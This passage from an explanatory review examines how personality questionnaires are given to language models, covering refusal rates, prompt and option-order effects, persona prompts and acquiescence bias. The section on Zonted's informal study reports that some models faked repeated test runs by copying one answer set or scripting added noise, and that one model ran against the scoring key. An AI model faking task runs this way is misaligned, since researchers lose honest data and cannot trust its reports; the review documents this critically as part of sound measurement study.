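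Another solution is to drop the items that a model doesn't answer and average the rest, but then models that skip different items are scored on different tests. The imaginary respondent who scored 25 on the extraversion scale of the OEJTS, and so came out as an E, averaged 3.125 over eight items after the reverse-keyed answers were flipped. Without the two items about parties and going out on the town, the average is 3.0, equivalent to a score of 24. That makes the respondent an I, even though the remaining answers are the same.

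Researchers can also offer "not applicable" as an option. This separates a neutral answer to a question about parties from a rejection of the question, whereas a forced 3 could mean either. The scorer still has to decide how to handle the missing score.

Finally, researchers can rewrite the items. Zheng and colleagues turned Big Five items into open-ended questions about how a model uses language, asked psychologists to review the new wording, and had a second model score the replies. This removes the references to parties and the answer options. But the result is a new questionnaire, so the evidence that the original works in people no longer applies directly.

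### How often models decline

Shao and colleagues give the most detailed figures on non-answers. Besides the OEJTS and a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, they used five instruments on moral foundations, utilitarian judgement, moral disengagement, social dominance and sadistic impulses. They tested each model in Chinese and English and told it to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI.

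After retries, 13.3 percent of the items had no usable answer. Every model had a higher rate in English than in Chinese (17.2 percent against 9.5 percent overall), and the difference was especially large for Kimi-K2 (34.1 percent against 6.5 percent). Across both languages, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, at 37.8 percent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 1.9 percent. Gemini-2.5-Flash, from the same family, had a rate of 16.8 percent, so the provider alone does not explain the differences.

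The personality tests had far more gaps than the tests of harmful attitudes.

| Instrument or scale | Items without a usable answer |
|---|---|
| OEJTS, all items | 17.2% |
| OEJTS, extraversion only | 35.6% |
| Big Five questionnaire, all items | 17.8% |
| Big Five questionnaire, extraversion only | 24.9% |
| Big Five questionnaire, emotional stability only | 27.4% |
| Social dominance, moral disengagement, sadistic impulses | under 3.1% each |

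The pattern makes sense, because an assistant doesn't need a social life to reject cruelty, but many extraversion items ask about one. Extraversion scores in this study are therefore often based on only some of the items. On the OEJTS, almost three of the eight extraversion items were missing on average.

These figures probably understate how often the models declined at first. Shao and colleagues tried each item up to five times and kept the first usable number, retrying even when the model answered "N/A", which the instructions allowed. If a model declines on 80 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it declines five times in a row 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), so the published data would show a number in the other 67 percent of cases. A model that declines half the time would appear to answer 97 percent of the time. The category also includes empty or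 unreadable replies as well as refusals, so it does not measure inapplicability alone.

To test how much the wording matters, the researchers repeated the study with a slightly different prompt that opened with "Please complete the following" instead of "You are now completing the". The options and the rule about "N/A" stayed the same. Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, while other models' scores shifted more, sometimes in only one language. Scores changed most on the moral foundations questionnaire, and non-answers changed most on the Big Five questionnaire. However, the first prompt ran in April 2026 and the second in June, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of any updates a provider may have made to a model in between.

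### Changing the wording, labels and order

Gupta and colleagues had already tested larger changes of wording in 2023. They gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, using templates from three earlier studies. One template had lettered options, another put numbered options before the statement, and the third asked for a score from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning agree. They then reversed the options or the direction of the scale in each template. ChatGPT's average scores for two of the traits were as follows:

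| Template | Extraversion, original / reversed | Neuroticism, original / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.57 / 4.02 | 4.27 / 4.02 |
| Numbered options | 3.22 / 3.72 | 3.20 / 3.75 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.47 / 3.60 | 2.52 / 3.55 |

Across the original templates, ChatGPT's scores range from strongly extraverted to slightly introverted. Gupta and colleagues made 30 comparisons between pairs of prompts for each model. The difference was statistically significant in 29 of them for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 for the Llama models. The templates differ in several ways at once, so the experiment does not show which difference mattered.

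The results on option order are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which prompts it compared. One passage describes comparing each template with its own reversed version, but another describes comparing the reversed templates with one another, which would test wording again instead of option order. This inconsistency matters less for ChatGPT than for the Llama totals, because ChatGPT's scores differed between almost all pairs of the six prompts.

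The bottom row of the table also looks suspicious, because the original and reversed scores for each trait add up to about 6. ChatGPT may have kept choosing similar numbers after their meanings were swapped, which would be a serious failure. But the same pattern would appear if ChatGPT answered consistently and the researchers did not convert the numbers after the swap. Their description of the method isn't enough to tell which happened, so a reader would need the original answers and the scoring code.

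Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied option labels more systematically, using 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey instead of personality items. They measured "A-bias", the probability that a model chooses the label A, averaged over every possible order of the answers, minus the probability expected by chance. Suppose a model gives A a probability of .8 whether A stands for "male" or "female". Its A-bias is .8 − .5 = .3. Its answers look like those of a population that is 80% male in one order and 80% female in the other. Averaged over both orders, they are split evenly.

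All 43 models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A, especially those with up to a few billion parameters. After the researchers averaged over the orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. The answers of models with post-training varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. This result shows that an apparent preference can come entirely from the labels, which researchers can check for with any questionnaire. It does not show that preferences on personality tests would also disappear after averaging, because an even split is a reasonable answer for a model that has no sex or health insurance.

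Later work on option order has produced mixed results. Zheng and colleagues reversed the options in a Big Five inventory given to GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3 at a temperature of 0. The answers to the two versions had a weighted kappa of .401, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in newer models, reversing the options raised the average score by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.13), equivalent to 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

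Newer models may be less sensitive to order, but the two results don't establish this, because they come from different questions and measures. For example, if half the answers rise by a point and half fall by a point, the average stays the same even though the individual answers agree poorly. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) gives separate figures for each test for refusals and for sensitivity to the prompt, the option order and paraphrasing, which makes it easier to tell these problems apart.

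### What a paper has to disclose

A paper should give the full prompt, including the system message, the items in the language used, and the labels and order of the options. It should also give the model's answer to each item and state whether the model received the items one at a time or the whole questionnaire at once.

A study must give each model's exact name and the dates of testing. Fedorinina and colleagues give access dates, but their list of models has GPT-5.6-Luna while their table of dates has GPT-6-Luna. A study should also give the temperature as a number where one is available, because "default" can mean different things at different companies and can change without notice. It should also report the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

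The paper must then explain how the researchers scored replies: which tokens or phrases counted, whether the score used the top option or a weighted mean, and how they handled reversed scales. For missing answers, it should give the number of retries, the rate of refusals on the first attempt, and the number of items left in each score. Shao and colleagues kept the raw output of every attempt, which a reader would need to calculate the first-attempt refusal rate.

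## Which types models receive, and whether they stay the same

In the best-known result, Huang and colleagues (2023) classified ChatGPT as an ENFJ and Google's Bard as an ISTJ. Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues (2024), in *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT*, ran the 16Personalities test ten times on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and also got ENFJ on average. Pan and Zeng, however, got ENTJ for ChatGPT. Heston and Gillette, using the OEJTS, also got ENTJ for ChatGPT, and reported INTJ for Claude 3 Opus and leanings towards INFJ for Gemini and Grok.

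Two informal, self-published reports cover newer models, and INTJ is the most common OEJTS result in both. They are a post on the personal blog Zonted and AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026).

| Study | Models | Questionnaire | Runs | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Zeng, 2023 | six, two of them chatbots | 93 two-option questions | one set of counts each | ChatGPT ENTJ, GPT-4 INTJ, Bloom ISTJ, Baichuan-7B ENFP, Baichuan-13B INFP, OpenLlama INFJ |
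| Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5 | 16Personalities | 10 | ENFJ on average, INFJ in 4 runs |
| La Cava and colleagues, 2024 | 12 open models | 16Personalities | 30 each at two temperatures | mostly ENFJ; at the low temperature, Mixtral INFJ, Mistral ESFJ, Vicuna ENTJ |
| AI Psychometrics Lab, 2026 (informal) | 12 | OEJTS | 15 in total | INTJ in 10 runs; INFJ, ENTJ and ISFJ among the rest |
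| Zonted, undated (informal) | six chatbots | OEJTS | 100 each, by its own count | INTJ in 597 of 600 |

The current version of the study by La Cava and colleagues covers 12 models, two more than before. Fu and colleagues, who used the same 60 questions, got ENFJ for 19 of their 24 model versions.

### Why the same chatbot gets different types

ChatGPT came out as F on 16Personalities and as T on the other two questionnaires. At least two of these results were not close. Pan and Zeng counted 15 answers for T and 8 for F, and Rutinowski and colleagues found F clearly above 50 percent even after allowing for the spread between runs. But the studies also differed in their prompts and scoring, and perhaps in the version of ChatGPT, so we can't tell which difference explains why ChatGPT came out as F on one questionnaire and T on the others.

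The questionnaire is a likely cause. The 16Personalities items are single statements, so a chatbot can agree both that it relies on logic and that it cares about people's feelings. The other two questionnaires make it choose. One of Pan and Zeng's questions sets acting or speaking without thinking against reasoning logically and keeping emotions out of a decision, and a careful assistant will probably pick the second option. The balance of items also matters, since 16Personalities has about twice as many items that count towards F as towards T.

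AI Psychometrics Lab came closest to changing only the questionnaire. It sent every item in a fresh conversation, five times, and ran both the OEJTS and a 120-item Big Five inventory. The OEJTS gave INTJ in 10 of 15 runs without a persona. The lab's data also included types derived from the Big Five scores for five runs without a persona, and all five were ENFJ. Those five runs may not all be among the 15, but the whole sample's average Big Five scores also translate into ENFJ. Average scores were above the midpoint of 72 for extraversion (81.6, giving E), openness (86.9, N), agreeableness (104.3, F) and conscientiousness (107.7, J).

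The disagreement over T and F is not very surprising, because even in people, T/F scores correlate only moderately with agreeableness (.42). The disagreement over E and I is more surprising, since in people, E/I scores and Big Five extraversion measure much the same thing (.79). GPT-5.5, for example, scored 16 on the OEJTS, where 24 is the midpoint and low scores mean introversion. But in Zonted's follow-up with a 50-item Big Five test, its extraversion averaged 31.5, just above the midpoint of 30. Some OEJTS items may explain the gap. As the blog's author points out, a chatbot that says it "needs time alone" may simply be describing its circumstances.

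The letters J and N are more consistent. Every type reported for a chatbot in the studies above ends in J, except in a few stray runs and at higher temperatures. Most also contain N. Agreeing with every item would produce J on 16Personalities but P on the OEJTS, so a habit of agreeing or picking high numbers can't explain J on both tests. The J results also fit the high conscientiousness scores in both informal reports. Nearly all the chatbots share these two letters, so the letters are of little use for telling one chatbot from another.

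Some researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from the differences than the data support. Pan and Zeng compared two pairs of models and suggest that smaller models tend towards E and larger ones towards I. La Cava and colleagues suggest that Mixtral may be introverted because of its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Mixtral was the only one of their 12 models with that design, so this explanation is a guess.

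### What the 600 INTJ results amount to

By Zonted's account, the 600 results behind the figure of 597 out of 600 did not all come from separate tests. Claude Opus 4.7 took the test in 100 separate contexts, without access to its answers from the others, and came out as INTJ 99 times and ISTJ once. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a script that ran the test 100 times. GPT-5.5, running as Zonted's agent "Slo", read the test as a PDF and ran 100 iterations against the scoring key. GLM 5.1, Grok 4.3 and MiniMax 2.7 each answered the questions once, and Zonted then put each model's answers through the scorer 100 times.

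Scoring the same answers again must give the same type, so by this account 300 of the results amount to three observations. But the account can't be quite right for GLM, because its 100 results include two INTPs and have an average of 13.35 on the IE scale. A single set of whole-number answers would give the same whole-number score every time. On the summary page, AgentTune, the author counts all 600 results and says the dataset contains only honest administrations.

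The Big Five follow-up discusses the problem more openly. The author found that in about a third of the runs, the model had copied one set of answers 100 times or written a script that added random noise to it. The first Gemini profile came from such a script and put the model in a different group than the later, genuine runs did. The author identified genuine runs by comparing the spread of each run's answers with the spread of Claude's. This is a sensible way to catch crude copying, but it could also reject genuine runs from a model whose answers were much steadier than Claude's.

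The 100 Claude runs are still useful evidence, and so is the finding that all six models got the same type at least once. A model can't get INTJ on the OEJTS by giving every item the same number, so the models must have varied their answers, probably in response to the content. This makes INTJ on the OEJTS somewhat harder to dismiss than ENFJ on 16Personalities, which a model can get by agreeing with everything.

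### Repeated runs and temperature

How often a model's type changes under the same conditions depends mainly on how close its scores are to the cutoff. Rutinowski and colleagues ran ten chats in which ChatGPT averaged 51 percent on extraversion, with a standard deviation of 5.54. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 43 percent of runs should fall below the cutoff of 50 and give an I for introversion, and 4 out of 10 did. They concluded that ChatGPT might as well be either extraverted or introverted, which describes it better than ENFJ does.

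La Cava and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.01 to 0.7 and kept the models, questions and prompt the same. The Llama models, Gemma and Phi-3 still came out as ENFJ. Falcon, which had alternated between two types, now produced 12 of the 16. Results for Vicuna and SOLAR also became more varied, but less than Falcon's. Mixtral, which had mainly come out as INFJ, came out as ENFJ in about 30 percent of runs.

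On a Big Five inventory, the same change mostly affected neuroticism, which rose by 35 percent in Vicuna and 27 percent in Llama 3. These percentages make the rise look larger than it was, because neuroticism started low. Figures elsewhere in the study imply that Llama 3 started at about 1.5 out of 5, so its 27 percent rise was only about 0.4 points.

A method that reads the model's probabilities, such as the one Pan and Zeng used on open models, should give the same type on every run, but a small change in the answers could still change the type. Pan and Zeng typed Baichuan-13B as INFP, with 12 answers for F against 11 for T, and a tie of 11 to 11 between J and P. If one answer had changed from F to T and the tie had gone to J, the model would have been typed as INTJ. The paper describes the two types very differently, with INFPs as "highly adaptable and idealistic" and INTJs as experts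 at achieving their own goals.

Averaging can also make a model look steadier than its individual answers are. AI Psychometrics Lab reports that GPT-5.2's Big Five scores varied between runs by an average standard deviation of only 0.57, on scales from 24 to 120. Each item score was the mean of five answers. If those answers were independent, asking only once would multiply the spread by √5, to about 1.3. That spread is still small for such a long scale, but GPT-5.2 had only two ordinary runs. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest spread among the models with repeated runs, at 4.27, or about 9.5 without averaging by the same calculation.

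### Wording, conversation and language

Changing the prompt can move a score much further than running the same prompt again. Gupta and colleagues reported ChatGPT's extraversion scores under three original prompt templates. With a cutoff at the midpoint, ChatGPT would be an extravert under two of them and an introvert under the third. A hundred runs with any one template could have given the same letter, E or I, every time.

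The order of the items can matter only if the model sees more than one. La Cava and colleagues asked the questions individually and in random order, partly to avoid order effects. Rutinowski and colleagues asked all 60 items in one chat and started a new chat for each run. These precautions are reasonable, but they mean that the types describe a chatbot that has just started a conversation. Neither study retested a chatbot after an hour of small talk or an argument with a user.

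Pan and Zeng came closest to such a test when they put a few answered example questions before the questionnaire. Bloom's counts changed by one answer on three of the four pairs, and Baichuan-7B's counts did not change. But neither model had been tuned much to follow instructions, so we can't infer from their results how a modern chatbot would respond to the same examples.

These studies offer little evidence on whether a model's type changes with the language of the test. La Cava and colleagues tested only in English and acknowledge that other languages might give different results. Shao and colleagues used the OEJTS in Chinese and English, but many answers were missing, and for some models far more were missing in English. Such a model's English type would be based on fewer items than its Chinese type, so the two could differ even if it gave the same answer to every item it answered in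 both languages.

### New versions and further training

A product name such as ChatGPT or Grok covers a series of models, and the two informal reports show that a profile of one version may be a poor guide to the next. AI Psychometrics Lab describes Grok-4.1-fast as the most extraverted and assertive of the models it tested repeatedly, with almost no neuroticism. In Zonted's results, Grok 4.3 is the least extraverted of four models and has the highest neuroticism. To compare the two Big Five inventories, we can convert each score to a scale from 0 (the lowest possible) to 100 (the highest).

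| Trait | Grok-4.1-fast, AI Psychometrics Lab | Grok 4.3, Zonted |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 77 | 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 95 | 74 |
| Neuroticism | 1 | 20 |

The reports used different questionnaires and procedures, so the new version may not be the cause of their different results. Even so, the blog presents its result as proof that xAI's training produced a distinctive personality, and the lab calls Grok's profile an "agentic operator". The two accounts of what is distinctive about Grok are nearly opposite.

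Pan and Zeng isolated the effect of training more carefully. They trained Bloom further on Chinese Wikipedia, questions and answers, or exam problems, then repeated their test. Bloom's type changed after each kind of training.

| Further training | S–N | T–F | J–P | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14–12 | 13–11 | 12–10 | ISTJ |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 13–13 | 13–11 | 11–11 | INTP |
| questions and answers | 13–13 | 12–12 | 11–11 | INFP |
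| exam problems | 14–12 | 15–9 | 11–11 | ISTP |

Six letters changed across the three versions, all because of ties, which the scoring gives to N, F and P. If ties went to S, T and J, Bloom would be an ISTJ in every row. The three new types therefore look like three new personalities, even though most of the counts moved by only one answer.

The other model, OpenLlama, started as an INFJ and moved further. Training on exam problems changed its J–P counts from 14–8 to 10–12, which made it an INFP. Training on questions and answers changed T–F from 9–15 to 12–11, which made it an INTJ. Chinese Wikipedia changed S–N from 10–16 to 13–13, but the type stayed the same because the tie went to N. Pan and Zeng conclude that the training text can affect the T–F and J–P pairs in particular. OpenLlama's results are some evidence for that, although its S–N counts moved almost as far. But they trained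 only one version of each model on each kind of text, so we can't tell how much the counts would change if they repeated the training with the examples in a different random order.

### Giving a model a type by prompt

A chatbot with a type of its own might resist being assigned another. La Cava and colleagues tested this by telling each of their 12 models that it was a human with a particular type. The prompt named the type and described its strengths, typical careers, relationships and behaviour under stress. They did this for all 16 types, 30 times at each temperature, and measured how often the test returned the assigned type.

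| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Types the model received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR | 0.01 | .785 | .391 | matched 12 of the 16 requested types perfectly |
| Dolphin | 0.01 | .654 | .459 | matched 10 perfectly |
| NeuralChat | 0.01 | .577 | .479 | matched 9 perfectly |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.01 | .517 | .487 | matched 8 perfectly |
| Mixtral | 0.01 | .062 | .166 | INFJ or ENFJ, about equally often, for every request |
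| Mistral | 0.01 | .062 | .242 | ESFJ for every request |
| Vicuna | 0.01 | .062 | .242 | ENFJ for every request |
| Falcon | 0.7 | .079 | .062 | many types, whatever the request |

The standard deviations show that the accuracy of .062 came from a model giving the same type every time rather than from random guessing, which would produce about the same mean (1 in 16, or .0625). If a model always comes out as ESFJ, its accuracy is 1 for ESFJ and 0 for the other 15 types. The mean is then .0625 and the standard deviation across the types is .242, exactly as in the table. Splitting the answers evenly between two types gives the same mean but a standard deviation of .165, which is close to Mixtral's. A model that picked types at random would have an accuracy near .06 for every type, with a standard deviation of about .04. Falcon at the higher temperature comes closest to this.

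The researchers call models such as Mistral "closed-minded" because these models keep their own traits. But Mistral and Mixtral may not have received the persona descriptions at all, perhaps because the software dropped the system message. In the Big Five version of the experiment, the persona prompts changed both models' scores by exactly 0.0 percent on all five traits at the low temperature. A model that reads a long description of an anxious person would normally change at least a few answers, even if it plays the part badly. One could check whether the descriptions were missing by looking at the full text that each model received.

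Vicuna tested as ENTJ with no persona, but as ENFJ whichever of the 16 types it was told to be. Telling it that it was a human with a described personality may have been enough to change the result, whatever the description contained.

La Cava and colleagues then added a suitable profession, chosen by psychologists, to each prompt. This clearly helped only the four models that already followed the personas well. Nine of the 12 models reproduced ENFJ almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence that they followed the persona, because most of them tested as ENFJ without one.

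Pan and Zeng had similar success with ChatGPT. A role description changed its type from ENTJ to INFP, and its answers on the first pair went from 12 E and 9 I to 1 E and 20 I. The same method shifted Bloom's totals by no more than two answers on any pair, and Baichuan-7B kept its type.

When a persona prompt works, it shows that the model can give answers that match a description. It also makes the default type look less like a fixed property of the model. The instructions that produce an INFP result and the training that produces an ENFJ result both give the model a character, and the test results describe whichever character is answering. The default character may still be consistent and worth describing, but a company that puts its own instructions in the system message may be using a different one.

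### Giving a model a type by training

Training can build an assigned character into a model's weights, so no prompt has to describe it. *Extroversion or Introversion?* (2024) compares ways of controlling a model's personality and reports accuracies of 98.9 to 100 percent for MBTI letters and types. For Llama 2 13B, for example, the accuracy is 99.4 percent for E and 99.71 percent for ENFJ.

The 99.71 percent accuracy for ENFJ is probably the share of reply pairs in which the trained model gave the preferred reply the higher score, not the share of tests in which it came out as ENFJ. Accuracy usually has the first meaning in preference training, where developers show a model pairs of replies and train it to favour one of each pair. The figures also appear beside a "chosen score", a "rejected score" and the difference between them, which are standard measures in that method. A high accuracy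 shows that the model learned to tell the two kinds of reply apart, but finding its type would require a separate test, ideally with questions unlike those in the training data.

Even a perfect result on such a test would have limited meaning for models that were not trained to have a particular type. If developers can train the same model to be any of 16 types, its original type was one of many possible outcomes of training. La Cava and colleagues found that NeuralChat and Dolphin followed the persona prompts in more than half of the tests, while Mistral, the 7-billion-parameter model they are both built on, never changed type. The later training of NeuralChat and Dolphin had changed how they responded to a described character.

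### What a repeated type can hide

Some models return the same type almost every time under one fixed procedure. Claude is the clearest example, with 99 INTJs out of 100. The type does not reliably stay the same when the questionnaire or prompt changes, and even within one procedure, a model's scores can vary a lot while its type stays the same. Suppose a model averages 16 on the IE scale of the OEJTS, where anything up to 24 counts as I. Its scores could have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, with most runs between 9 and 23, and it would still score as an introvert in about 99 runs out of 100. Psychologists would not call a scale precise if a person's scores varied that much from one week to the next.

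A shared type can also hide differences between models. GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 were both INTJs in the Zonted experiment, but GPT-5.5 scored 10 on the JP scale, close to the minimum of 8, while GLM averaged 21.2, close to the cutoff of 24. GPT-5.5's answers therefore expressed a much stronger preference for structure, which is what the J indicates.

The opposite problem arises when models really are alike. In people, psychologists usually judge reliability by whether a test keeps telling the same individuals apart. A simple version of this is

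reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs)

In Zonted's Big Five results, Claude, GPT and Gemini had average extraversion scores of 31.4, 31.5 and 32.5, a variance between models of about 0.37. If each model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of only one point, the reliability would be 0.37/1.37, or .27, far below the usual minimum of .70. Each model would answer very consistently, but a single run would be little help in identifying which model had taken the test. The problem is more extreme with four-letter types, because if every model is an INTJ on every run, there is no variance between models. The label is then perfectly repeatable but can't distinguish one model from another.

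## Answering by position on the scale instead of by content

A model can get the same personality type on every run because it favours high numbers, or whichever option is labelled A. Psychologists call this a response bias. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that puts the effect at around 10 percent in human surveys.

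### Why constant agreement looks like consistency

Suppose three models take an extraversion scale with ten forward-keyed items. One answers 4 to every item, one answers 3 and one answers 2, so their totals are 40, 30 and 20. Each model's answer to one item predicts its other nine, so Cronbach's alpha is 1. By the usual standard, the scale is perfectly consistent and clearly separates the three models.

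When five of the items are replaced with reverse-keyed ones, the first model agrees both that it talks a lot and that it is quiet. Its answers cancel out, and it scores 30, the midpoint. The other two models also score 30, so the differences between the models disappear, although each model answers exactly as it did before. If a little random variation kept the totals apart, alpha would probably be negative, because the variance of the totals would be smaller than the sum of the item variances.

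### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Sühr and colleagues looked for this contradiction in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had taken online. For each respondent, they flipped the reverse-keyed answers, then subtracted their average from the average of the forward-keyed answers. The difference, which they call "agree bias", should be near 0 for someone who answers by content and is 4 for a program that always answers 5.

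People's agree bias averaged close to 0, as expected. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people's, which is suggestive but within the human range. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each had a bias of about 1.5, which would be very unusual for a person (p < .005).

In a second experiment, the researchers used the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five inventory, and gave each model 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing. Factor analysis of people's answers to the BFI-2 sorts the items into five blocks, one per trait, with the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items of each trait loading in opposite directions. No model's answers produced five clean blocks. When the models saw one item at a time, only GPT-4's answers separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and only to a limited extent.

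The researchers then measured how well the intended structure fit the answers, using an index on which .95 or more is acceptable. The figures below are averages over the five traits, for models that could see their earlier answers.

| Respondents | Alpha | Fit, one factor per trait | Fit, three narrower factors per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | .78 | .55 |
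| GPT-3.5 | .72 | .74 | .39 |
| Llama 2 | .94 | .49 | .61 |

The simplest structure doesn't fit people's answers well either, but a more detailed one fits much better, and adding a factor for acquiescence makes the fit acceptable or very close to it. With that factor added, the calculation did not reach a solution for any of the language models. Llama 2 nevertheless had a higher alpha than people, so a researcher who checked only alpha would have concluded that the questionnaire worked better on Llama 2.

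The personas may explain part of the failure, since facts about hobbies and jobs give a model little basis for varying its answers along five separate traits. They can't explain the bias toward agreeing, which the researchers measured without personas. But three models from 2023 are too few to show how much of the difference between models comes from such a bias.

### Separating the trait from the bias

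In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 post-trained models, 46 of them open and 10 proprietary. They gave the models the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five inventory with nearly balanced keying, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They also used 24 instruments on risk-taking that 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries.

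They describe a single answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, and ε is random error. The keying, k, is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias, b, is positive if the respondent tends to choose high numbers and negative if they tend to choose low ones. The trait shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

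Over many items the random errors roughly cancel out, so the average answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and to the reverse-keyed items (R, before flipping) are

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Solving for the two unknowns gives an estimate of each:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, just above the midpoint. Its bias estimate is 8.0/2 − 3 = 1.0, half the largest possible value. The model would score 4.2 and look very outgoing on the forward-keyed items alone, but would score 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and look withdrawn on the reverse-keyed items alone. Sühr and colleagues define agree bias as the difference between those two scores, which here is 2.0, twice the bias estimate.

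The same reasoning shows what makes respondents differ from one another. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Leaving out random error, the correlation ρ is the bias variance minus the trait variance, divided by the sum of the two. Rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

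bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation (ρ) of −1 means that all the variation comes from the trait, 0 means an even split between trait and bias, and +1 means that all of it comes from bias. Random error pulls ρ towards 0 and the estimated share from bias towards one half, which makes people and models look more alike than they are. This effect is small with at least 24 items of each kind per trait.

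### What 56 models' answers showed

The two groups had correlations of opposite sign on every trait.

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models, without constant answerers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.73 | +.73 | +.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −.74 | +.64 | +.57 |
| Extraversion | −.75 | +.81 | +.74 |
| Agreeableness | −.69 | +.61 | +.55 |
| Neuroticism | −.82 | +.68 | +.59 |

For neuroticism, the formula gives a bias share of (1 + .68)/2 = 84 percent in models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9 percent in people. Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people.

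Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items, which would also have determined their type on any MBTI-style test. Four were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the fifth had 30 billion. Leaving these models out lowers the bias share only to about 78 to 87 percent, so these five models alone do not explain the result.

These percentages describe differences between models, not the portion of each answer that comes from bias. If every assistant were equally conscientious, conscientiousness would add nothing to the variation between models, and even a modest bias could account for most of what remained. The bias estimates for individual models are therefore as informative as the percentages.

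The strength of the bias depends only weakly on model size. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between size and bias strength was between −.14 and −.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, though the difference was significant only for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias was no larger than a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

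Meyer and colleagues add that both groups of models look consistently worse when compared with the average of all the people. They consider this comparison fairer because averaging removes the random errors in individual answers. But averaging also cancels out people's opposing tendencies to choose high or low numbers. The average will therefore look less biased than most actual people, so the comparison with individuals is the better guide to whether a proprietary model is unusual.

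The researchers also scored each model separately on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, using every instrument that had enough of both. The average bias was .23 for proprietary models and .48 for open ones. The units are unclear, because one model had a value of .99 while the paper's formula implies a maximum of .5. The difference between the groups is still informative. Even leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus had noticeably different profiles on the two sets of items. Someone who wanted a model to look bold or cautious could partly achieve that by choosing which items to keep.

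### Why consistency falls as keying becomes balanced

Meyer and colleagues compared all 29 instruments (the five Big Five scales and the 24 on risk). For each, they recorded the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items across the 56 models, after flipping the scores on reverse-keyed items. In the lottery task, for example, a reverse-keyed problem is one where the risky option is A instead of B. A model that tends to choose the risky option should switch letters between the two kinds of problem, unlike one that tends to choose B.

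The more reverse-keyed items an instrument had, the less consistent the models looked, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha became negative, reaching −.52 on one task.

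The response model predicts a fall of this kind. If a proportion p of a long scale's items are reverse-keyed, the average covariance between two flipped items works out at

trait variance + (1 − 2p)² × bias variance

The bias counts in full on an all-forward scale, where p is 0, and looks like a trait, but it cancels out on a balanced scale, where p is .5. We can calculate how much of the apparent consistency should remain by using bias shares of 85 percent for models and 12 percent for people, both within the ranges found for the Big Five.

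| Reverse-keyed items | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| a quarter | 36% | 91% |
| half | 15% | 88% |

Answering by position accounts for the high alphas researchers have reported for models on mostly forward-keyed questionnaires. A high alpha is therefore more worrying when the questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items.

The pattern held when the researchers showed the models their earlier answers, read the probabilities directly, or reversed the order of the options. Across ten such conditions, the correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95, and small and large models gave nearly the same result. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the pattern, because the correlations between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages hardly changed when the researchers dropped the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation.

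### What causes the bias, and how far the result reaches

Sühr and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause. Human raters may prefer replies that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences might learn to agree with questionnaire items too. That would make models lean the same way, but in the data from Meyer and colleagues, some lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones.

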